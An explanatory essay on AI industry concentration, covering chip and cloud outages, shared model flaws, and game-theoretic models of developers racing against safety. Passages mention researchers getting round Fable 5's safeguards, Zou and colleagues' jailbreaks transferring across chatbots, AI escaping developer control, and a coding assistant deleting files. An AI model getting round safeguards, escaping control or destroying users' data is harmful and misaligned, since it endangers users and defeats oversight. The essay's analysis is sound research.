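A powerful earthquake struck off the east coast of Taiwan on 3 April 2024. TSMC evacuated factories and scrapped some unfinished wafers, but it had more than 70 percent of its machines running again within ten hours and all within three days. A war or blockade could stop production for much longer. Other foundries could not quickly replace TSMC's output, because they are much smaller and a chip designed for one company's process usually needs redesigning for another's.

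An interruption to chipmaking reaches customers slowly, because the chips already in data centres keep working. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing and factories normally add 100 a year. If the factories stop for six months, there are 150 units at the end of the year instead of 200. No one loses access when the factories stop, but anyone who was counting on the missing 50 units has to wait.

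Damage to a data centre cuts the supply of computing immediately, but a large cloud company can often replace it from its other sites, which a provider with a single site cannot do. In March 2026 drones struck several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that customers had to move their work to Amazon's other data centres.

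### One flaw in many products

If many companies build their products on the same model, those products share its mistakes. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a model that estimates demand for consumer goods using gender stereotypes. Every manufacturer that relies on it makes too much or too little of the same things. If the manufacturers used different models, some of their errors would cancel out.

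Safeguards can fail in the same way. The June controls followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic offered the model through its own apps and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the same weakness was presumably present wherever customers used it. Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was, because in its tests several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Its fix also affected all Fable 5 users. Financial Express reports that a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but could also flag more legitimate coding requests.

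Separate developers can have the same flaw too. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Even a small shared risk takes away much of the benefit of having ten suppliers. If each still fails 1 percent of the time, but a tenth of that downtime comes from a flaw they all share, all ten are down together for about nine hours a year.

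### Can large suppliers buy reliability?

Large suppliers can afford spare sites, backup power and specialist engineers. If the single supplier in the example failed only 0.1 percent of the time, its customers would lose about nine hours of service a year instead of 88, and most would prefer it to any of the ten.

Whether everyone would be better off with the single reliable supplier depends on how quickly the damage grows with the size of an outage. If losing the whole service is ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it, the single supplier's outages do a tenth as much damage over time as those of the ten suppliers. But a complete failure may be much worse than that, because users have no other supplier to turn to. If the damage grows with the square of the share lost, a complete failure is 100 times as bad as losing a tenth. The two arrangements then do almost equal damage, so the single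 supplier has to be about ten times as reliable as each of the ten to break even.

Microsoft's outage suggests that money can buy only so much reliability. The company had two gateways and moved Teams traffic from one to the other as a routine precaution. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the lost capacity, the extra traffic and peak American demand would together have been within normal limits without a software defect. The spare servers helped little because they ran the same faulty software. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller and divide its gateway capacity into separate parts. One part could then more easily fail without the others, as one of several small companies can, provided that Microsoft doesn't install the same defect in every part.

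The outage record doesn't show whether larger suppliers are more reliable. A tracker cited by Financial Express counted 18 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, compared with 44 in the previous six years. But these companies now run far more data centres, and the count leaves out smaller providers. Exame's *O Claude caiu?* (2026) reports more than 160 incidents at Anthropic between January and 5 August, or about five a week, but many were periods of poor performance rather than full outages.

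Having many suppliers also helps less during a shortage. If ten suppliers are each running at 95 percent of capacity and one fails, the other nine would have to run at almost 106 percent to take on its customers. Some of those customers would have to wait until the failed supplier recovered.

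## Do fewer developers race less and spend more on safety?

Outsiders rarely learn when a developer cuts a safety test short to release an AI model sooner, so economists have studied how competition affects safety mainly with formal models. In these models, developers race one another and precautions slow them down. Most of the models find that the race becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows. The exceptions depend on whose mistakes can cause a catastrophe and on what developers know about one another.

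### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

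Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it also raises the risk of disaster by ε when it would have won anyway. With n equal teams, that happens one time in n, so its expected loss is ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

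If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. An extra team makes every other team less likely to win, so each has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous. But skimping on safety still improves a team's chances of winning by as much as before.

The effect can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk still rises with more teams, from 56 percent with two to 72 percent with five. If μ is 6, so that capability matters much more than skimping on safety, the risk falls from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent. The most capable team always wins, so the winner takes risks only if every team's capability is below the cut-off for risk-taking. With two teams the cut-off is 1.5, and both fall below it one time in 16. With five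 teams it rises to 3, but all five fall below it only one time in 32.

This exception probably doesn't apply to today's developers, who can compare their released models with those of their rivals. If every team knows every other team's capability, as Armstrong and colleagues assume in one version of their model, adding teams always increases the danger. The leading team can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second, and that lead is smaller on average when there are more teams. But developers keep their newest models secret for a time, so they know less about their rivals than this version assumes. *Racing to the Precipice* treats information about rivals as mostly harmful, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that it can also reduce the risk, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

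The model can't show whether a monopolist would be careful, because teams in it skimp on safety only to beat other teams. A team without rivals would therefore choose complete safety by assumption.

### When any developer can cause the catastrophe

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes that any developer can cause a disaster, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model only the winner can. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make its product more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone suffers the disaster. A developer that is more cautious than its most reckless rival therefore loses customers without making itself any safer, so all developers end up with the same level of restriction.

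In Polborn's model, a sole developer takes less risk because it has no rival to beat. Risk is highest with two developers, and adding more makes each of them more cautious. In one example, winning the market is worth a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe, and a product 5 percent stronger than its only rival has more than four times the rival's chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is then 42 percent with two developers, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. These are the best outcomes the model allows, because it always has another equilibrium in which every developer is as reckless as possible.

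The two models differ in how much a developer endangers itself by being reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that danger shrinks as the number of developers grows, because a developer's own AI can do harm only if it wins. In Polborn's, taking more risk than everyone else endangers the developer equally whether it has one rival or nine, while a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

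Polborn's assumption seems more realistic for an AI that escapes its developer's control, since that could happen at a company in third place. But he also assumes that all developers face the same threshold, so in his model ten developers at a given level are no more dangerous than one. If developers can make separate mistakes, each extra developer adds risk. For example, if ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 18 percent.

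### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In a later model that Polborn worked on, more competitors do increase the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) considers firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Spending on safety makes "doom" less likely but slows the firm down.

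Suppose a regulator splits one firm into two. The industry still has the same chips and researchers, but the two new firms worry about losing to each other, so they move some of those resources from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. A merger has the opposite effect.

Firms also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. For example, suppose a firm values winning at 100 and doom at −300, whoever causes it. If AGI carries a 20 percent risk of doom, the winner can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If more competition raises the risk to 30 percent, the winner can expect −20, and the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it regardless, the firm can expect −90 if it loses and −20 if it wins, so it still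 tries to win. In UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda likewise explains that firms might continue because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they were in the market.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes doom less likely once AGI arrives if the market is below the critical size, but more likely if the market is above it. A plausible reason is that well-funded firms will reach AGI soon in any case. If AGI is worth having, a firm that is already fast gains little from going faster and can put more into safety. If AGI is expected to be harmful, a firm holds back mainly to postpone the harm, and it can't postpone it for long when all its rivals are well funded.

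A limit on each firm's compute could therefore make a crowded market safer but a market with a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, giving them room to pursue both safety and new capabilities. It is hard to know whether the AI industry is above or below the critical size. Some of its leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions, as firms above that size would, but they may also do so because they believe AGI is worth having despite the danger.

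### The value of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research into more capable models. At full speed, capability research takes half of the compute, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The length and the risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

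Delay helps because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. But delay also keeps dangerous models in use longer before the period ends. Gan therefore defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. Cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risks, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If V is 1 percent, a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01. If safety research achieved nothing, V would be negative and nobody would have a reason to slow down.

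A developer that finishes a month sooner gains in two ways. Its profits arrive earlier, which is worth the monthly interest rate r. It also has a better chance of winning the prize of commercial leadership, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here N is the number of developers, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The cost is that the industry's hazard rises by V/N, because each developer is the source of one Nth of it. Setting the gain equal to the cost and multiplying by N gives the point at which a racing developer stops slowing down:

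V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The catastrophe would destroy every developer's future profits, but each developer counts only the loss of its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Under a common rule, all developers speed up or slow down together, so the full V counts against r alone. The prize drops out of the comparison because no developer's odds of winning it improve when everyone arrives earlier.

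With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the interest term is 0.75 percent and the prize term is 7.5 percent. A racing developer therefore accepts another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under a common rule. At this value of κ, a developer a year ahead of a rival is about 2.5 times as likely as the rival to win the prize.

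| Who sets the pace | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Two developers racing | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Three developers racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four or five developers racing | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |

These percentages come from an illustrative calibration and don't estimate the real risk. Gan chose κ so that three developers would use half of their compute for capability research, and the 75 percent follows from that choice. Only the differences between the rows are results, and they depend on the assumed size of the prize.

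The common rule in the table would nearly stop capability research for years, which few governments would accept. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, it would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent. Having two developers instead of three, without the rule, would lower the chance to 53 percent, so in this calibration removing one competitor reduces the risk almost as much as a coordinated delay of a year.

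If one of the three developers alone adopted the common rule's pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and a small prize can make them speed up.

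In Gan's model, requiring every developer to use 25 percent of its compute for safety doesn't end the race either. The requirement reduces the danger at any given speed, but developers respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75 to 54 percent. Because developers in this model don't choose their own safety spending, it can show whether fewer developers race less, but not whether they spend more on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model covers both questions.

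### How much depends on the assumptions

In the table, the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. If one developer split into two, each would be half as dangerous as the original, which is hard to believe if each could lose control of its own models. Gan therefore also tries a version in which each developer's hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are. It is set at a third of the table's total, so the two versions match when there are three developers.

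In this version, the point at which developers stop slowing down is highest with three developers. The formula gives 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Five developers would therefore race no faster than two, but they would create two and a half times as much cumulative hazard because more projects could go wrong. If two developers had a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, five would have an 82 percent chance. In Gan's calibrated cases, which range from one developer to five, total risk still rises with each added developer. A merger would then help mainly by removing a source of danger, and it might not slow the remaining developers.

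A lower level of danger changes the result more. When Gan sets the full-speed risk at 25 percent, a racing developer stops at 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's figure instead of 33 times. The common rule lowers the risk from 25 percent to about 4 percent. The contest is also much weaker in the refitted model, where a year's head start improves a developer's odds by only about 12 percent. Developers who expect less danger hurry even without a large prize. If the prize didn't depend on speed at all, they would still use 5.2 percent of compute for capability research, compared with 0.33 percent when the full-speed risk is 75 percent.

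If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, even developers with no prize to compete for would put more than half their compute into research, so the model can no longer fit a race at that pace. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates also cover slower takeoffs, so they should be lower than the full-speed risk used in the model. But someone who thinks the risk is small even at full speed has little reason to favour merging developers for safety.

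Developers could also slow down without a merger if they all published their findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead of the others, so speed wouldn't help it win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, so it would have to consider all the hazard its work added. In Gan's model, developers then choose the same pace as under a common rule.

This works by removing the reward for discovery, which patents are supposed to protect. It also requires complete and immediate publication. A company that releases an open-weight model months after training it has already had a head start and may keep its best methods secret. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

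### Would a sole developer slow down?

With one developer (N = 1), Gan's formula gives V = r, the same as under a common rule. But the common rule maximises the developers' joint profits without counting the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A sole developer could therefore behave as the formula predicts and still develop AI faster than is good for the public.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines when a developer should release a model that may be unsafe. Suppose a safe model would earn $1 billion in each of two periods, but there is a 25 percent chance that the model is unsafe. An unsafe model causes an accident in its first period of use, which costs the developer $4 billion, and the developer then withdraws it. Testing takes one period and reliably shows whether the model is safe.

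If a sole developer releases the model immediately, it can expect to lose $0.25 billion in the first period and earn $0.75 billion in the second, or $0.5 billion in all. If it tests first, it can expect $0.75 billion, so it waits. If two developers have the same technology and both wait, they share the market and can each expect $0.375 billion. If one releases early and keeps 90 percent of the market once the other enters, it can expect $0.425 billion. Each therefore has a reason to release early, but if both do, each can expect only $0.25 billion.

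This example supports the case for a monopoly only if the test is reliable. If testing catches only 70 percent of unsafe models, waiting is worth $0.45 billion to the sole developer, which is less than immediate release is worth, so it releases immediately. Suppose the accident does $16 billion of harm in total, including the $4 billion that the developer pays, and customers gain as much from a safe model as the developer does. Early release then has an expected loss to society of $1 billion, while testing first has an expected gain of $0.3 billion. If the developer had to pay $8 billion for the accident instead of $4 billion, it would test first, which is the better choice for society.

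Choi and colleagues also find that competition can delay release. If testing reveals little and the developers' technologies are similar, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's release. When the risk is high enough, no developer releases early, however many there are.

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) also proposes making developers liable, to give them a reason to wait. But a developer can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no court to make it pay. In Gan's model, even if each developer took into account all the hazard from its own research, developers competing for the prize would still have a 33 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

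A monopolist may also have less reason to prevent ordinary accidents, because dissatisfied customers can't leave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage considerable spending on safety for many kinds of accident, since safety is hard to separate from product quality. For example, a company that wants to sell a coding assistant has to stop it from deleting customers' files. The paper also argues that developers neglect research into catastrophic risks, which competition doesn't reward in this way. A merger could therefore lead to more care about catastrophes but less about everyday faults.

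### Replacement and pre-emption

Economists have long disagreed about whether a monopolist innovates faster or slower than other firms. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow identified what economists now call the replacement effect. A monopolist that launches a better product takes sales from its own old one, so it gains less than a newcomer would. Suppose a sole developer earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $16 billion from a better one. The better model would add only $6 billion a year to its earnings, while a newcomer selling the same model in competition with the old one might earn $9 billion.

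In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that the monopolist must also consider what it loses if the newcomer gets there first. If competition would cut the monopolist's profit to $3 billion, being first is worth $16 billion − $3 billion = $13 billion to the monopolist, compared with $9 billion to the newcomer. The monopolist has more to gain because two competing firms earn less in total than a monopolist does. It therefore has more than twice as much reason to hurry when it expects a challenger as when it doesn't.

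Hsu and Lambrecht's *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information* models an established firm that doesn't know how much a patent would cost its challenger. In the model, even a small chance of losing the patent makes the firm invest inefficiently early, when investing is no better for it than letting the challenger win.

Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the replacement effect can be the stronger one when the timing of a discovery is uncertain and the new product would make the old one nearly worthless. The monopolist and its challenger then both want the whole new market, but the monopolist still earns money from the old product while the search continues, so it spends less on research. AGI could well be this kind of product. A dominant developer might therefore race less hard than its challengers, although still harder than it would without them.

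The security of a sole developer's position depends on how long its lead lasts. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes leads that reinforce themselves from leads that disappear as rivals invest and imitate. A developer whose lead can disappear has to keep hurrying to stay in front. With a self-reinforcing lead, which resembles the growing lead that Korinek and Vipra described, it could slow down without being overtaken once it had beaten its rivals.

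### A single Western project

Some people have proposed merging the leading American or Western developers into one AI project, probably under government control. Gan's calibration suggests that merging three developers would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent if no one else were racing. The main objection is that China or another rival would still be racing. With one equally strong foreign developer as a fourth competitor, the merger would leave two competitors, and the risk would fall from 81 to 53 percent.

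Polborn's model is less favourable because the risk is highest with two developers. In the earlier example, going from four developers to two raises the risk from 35 to 42 percent. A Western project facing a single Chinese one would be this two-developer case.

A government project might also be more hostile to its rival than private companies are to theirs. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams don't know anyone's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. Merging four companies with an enmity of 0.5 into two state projects with an enmity of 1 would therefore leave the risk unchanged.

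The case for a merger is stronger if it gives the Western project a long lead. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project that pooled the compute of three equal developers could work about 73 percent faster than any one of them. It could use the extra speed to gain time for safety work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable. But a lead helps safety only if the project is willing to give it up, because a project that is 12 months ahead and stops for 12 months is level with its rival again.

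A single project also concentrates power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions the fear that a company with a decisive advantage could turn its economic dominance into political control. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a government could instead leave private developers in place and add a cautious public project of its own. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. In this case, an extra developer would make the race safer because it isn't trying to win at any cost.

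Foreign rivalry might also be easier to manage than the objection assumes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". In a model published by RAND, incentives favour faster development until states design ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including shared existential risks could create the conditions for cooperation. If the developers on each side merged, an agreement would have only two parties. That should make it easier to keep, as it does for a cartel, provided each side could detect the other's cheating.

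## Can a few rivals slow down without an agreement?

Two developers might slow down without an agreement if each expected that speeding up would make the other speed up too, just as fear of a price war can stop firms from undercutting each other. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave this out, because each developer chooses once how much effort to put into safety and can't respond when a rival hurries. Real developers can watch each other's releases and change course.

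### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total development it has done. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While both firms are at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The other firm's capability does not affect the risk.

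Each firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does. Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 12 percent and g is one half. Both firms start at the threshold, and the risk is the same at every level above it.

Racing means developing at full speed whatever happens. If both firms race, each one's profit grows by 20 − 12 = 8 percent a year. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold does. If both firms pace, they work at half speed and their profits grow by 4 percent a year, but the risk disappears. Both are therefore better off pacing if the annual risk is above 4 percent, which is the growth they give up. In general, the risk has to exceed (1 − g)(α − β).

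A firm can't get this result by slowing down alone. If it drops to half speed while its rival races, its profit shrinks by 2 percent a year (half of 20, minus 12), and it still faces the whole risk because the rival is now above the threshold.

A firm that is already ahead can benefit from slowing down alone. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and its rival, a little behind, will race regardless. If the leader slows down, it gives up 10 of its 20 points of growth, but no firm is above the threshold until the rival catches up. A temporary slowdown is therefore worthwhile if the risk is above 10 percent a year, or above (1 − g)α in general.

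These two limits, 4 and 10 percent, divide the levels of risk into three ranges. The table gives the value of the firms' prospects in years of current profit, at an interest rate of 10 percent.

| Annual risk above the threshold | Value to each firm if both race | Value to each firm if both pace | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 25.0 | 16.7 | Racing only |
| 6 percent | 12.5 | 16.7 | Racing or pacing |
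| 12 percent | 7.1 | 16.7 | Pacing only |

When the risk is low, the firms can't keep slowing down because either one can do better by racing. A firm that races sets the frontier, so its rival can't make the danger worse, and a slower rival only adds to the racing firm's profit.

When the risk is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium for two firms, because the firm that is ahead would prefer to slow down for a while. The argument fails in an exact tie, because if one firm slowed down, its rival would cross the threshold anyway.

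At intermediate levels of risk, both firms pace if each expects the other to pace for as long as it does so itself. If each expects the other to race, both race, even though they would be a third better off if both paced. Reducing a market to two developers therefore does not guarantee restraint. A credible public promise by one firm to pace for as long as the other does, and to race if it doesn't, might move both from racing to pacing. A promise to pace whatever happened would not be enough, because the other firm would gain more by racing. At a 6 percent risk, racing against a rival that never responded would be worth 50 years of current profit, compared with 16.7 years if both paced.

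### What firms count as a disaster

The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. They would race at a risk of 3 percent a year, which adds up to about a one-in-four chance of a disaster within a decade. Most of the public would presumably prefer them to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also considered the harm to everyone else.

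Restraint also depends on how far ahead of safety the firms already are. Two evenly matched firms above the threshold can remove the risk only by pausing until safety catches up, and they remain in danger during the pause. In the example with a 6 percent risk, they would pause for up to about three years, but if safety needed longer than that, they would keep racing indefinitely. With a 12 percent risk, they would pause for up to seven years. Firms that would have paced themselves from the beginning may therefore refuse to slow down if they start too late.

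Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth. If the threshold advanced at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the two limits would fall from 4 and 10 percent to 2 and 5 percent. A 6 percent risk would then exceed both limits, and only pacing would last. In versions of the model where the danger rises with distance above the threshold, more patient firms are also more willing to pace, since they give more weight to dangers that come late in a race.

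However, cooperation between firms won't always reduce risk. When a firm's own progress raises its profit fast enough, as in the example at a 6 percent risk, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each firm tolerates the other's risky turn because it expects one of its own, even though these turns could endanger everyone else.

### When rivals can't see each other's progress

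Pacing works in the example partly because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. AI developers, however, usually keep a new model to themselves for some time before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a version in which a fixed time passes between developing a capability and deploying it. Until then the rival can't see it, and it produces neither profit nor risk. (In reality an internal model could do harm before its release.)

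In the example, a firm that secretly races for a year ends up six months of full-speed work ahead of a rival that has been pacing. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't close the gap. As with secret discounts in a cartel, the cheat profits until the others notice, so cheating is more tempting when detection takes longer.

The acceptable delay depends heavily on the level of risk. At a risk of 6 percent a year, pacing remains possible with a delay of up to 5.9 years, but at 4.5 percent the limit is about 17 months. Above 10 percent, pacing is possible with any delay, and below 4 percent any delay rules it out. Real delays are probably much shorter than 17 months, but AI also changes much faster than this example. If everything happened ten times as fast, the 5.9-year limit would shrink to about seven months and the 17-month limit to about seven weeks, and an ordinary gap between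 training a model and releasing it could rule out pacing.

An outside evaluator with access to a company's unreleased models could shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as an example. If it reported each developer's internal progress, a rival could respond before the lead grew. This would make pacing possible at more levels of risk, but two firms could still race if each expected the other to, even when both could see each other's progress.

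Transparency can even make matters worse for a time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing a technology but can't restart. In the model, the danger comes only from development, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a definite point, but that point can be well beyond where a firm without an active rival would stop. In one example, such a firm would stop after 1.9 units of development, while two rivals might continue to 3.5.

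If each firm would take long enough to notice that the other had stopped, both may race until the disaster happens. Neither wants to stop first, because the one that does falls further behind every day until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm also suspects its rival may never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and with a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. With an intermediate amount, the firms may stop immediately or race to the end. In this intermediate case, faster news can at first remove the outcome in which both stop immediately. A firm that will soon hear whether its rival has stopped loses little by continuing until it knows, but if both wait for confirmation, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when news is faster still. Monthly reports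 on a rival's progress could therefore be less useful than continuous monitoring, and possibly worse than no reports.

### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing with one other participant to develop a technology.

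In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

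A winner who had been unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing all earnings from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had been unsafe in half of the rounds faced half that risk. The loser faced no such risk, and one player's setback did not harm the other.

From the second round onwards, participants chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time. The share was 64 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and about 56 percent in both the 60 percent and 90 percent groups. The researchers had predicted less unsafe behaviour at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but didn't find it. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

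The incentives help explain why a higher risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who is always safe against an always-safe rival ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes one unsafe choice against that rival wins the race with a setback risk of only 10 percent, and can expect about 99 points. If both players are unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7.

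The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's behaviour. In one of the main regressions, players had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if their rival had just done so. A player who would otherwise choose it 45 percent of the time would then choose it 66 percent of the time. The association was weaker but still clear in a more detailed regression.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, those who were behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe one, but the result was barely statistically significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in another. In simpler versions, the estimated effect was reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han found both the effect of position and the response to rivals in analyses they hadn't planned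 in advance.

### From volunteers to companies

The experiment shows that many people will take risks to win a race even when both players could earn more by being careful. It can't establish that a rival's unsafe choice causes an unsafe response, because the researchers didn't assign those choices at random. A pair may have become more reckless together for some other reason. Comparisons between the groups are also uncertain, because the researchers ran the groups at different times and with different populations. South Africans made up 69 percent of the lowest-risk group and 23 percent of the middle-risk group. The regressions adjust for nationality but can't adjust for every difference.

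Companies could show more or less restraint than volunteers playing for a few pounds. They have regulators, reputations and employees who may object, but also investors and far more money at stake. The experiment leaves out the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, that one firm's disaster ruins both, so it can't show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would make companies slow down.

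The results are evidence against relying on danger alone to produce restraint. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a simplified game with four strategies. A player could always be safe, always be unsafe, or start with either move and then copy the rival's last one. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium was to start safe and then copy, whereas at 60 percent players did best to start unsafe. In the experiment, however, participants were unsafe equally often at both risk levels.

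### Two level rivals can compete hardest

A market with only two firms can still be intensely competitive. Philippe Aghion and several co-authors explained why in 2001 and 2005. They compared firms that are evenly matched in technology with firms that have fallen behind, and found that tough competition gives evenly matched firms the strongest reason to innovate.

Suppose a firm with a technological lead earns $10 billion a year and the firm behind it earns nothing. If two firms with equal technology compete fiercely, they earn $1 billion each. Either one then gains $9 billion a year by moving ahead, while a firm that is behind gains only $1 billion by catching up. If equal firms compete less and earn $5 billion each, moving ahead and catching up are both worth $5 billion. Fierce competition therefore makes equal firms try harder to move ahead and discourages firms that are behind from catching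 up.

The concentration index doesn't measure how fiercely firms compete, since a market split equally between two firms scores 5,000 either way. The price war between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that leading AI developers are closer to fierce competition.

Aghion and four of these co-authors tested the idea on British companies' patents from 1973 to 1994. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, and the pattern was stronger in industries whose firms had similar levels of technology. These industries faced no risk of a shared catastrophe, so the findings are most relevant to AI in cases where the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model would race anyway. Patents also measure invention, and a company can invent more without cutting back on safety.

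### How quickly the lead changes hands

AI developers have been close to level for most of the past two years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since then, and that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest lead in that period, at just over three months.

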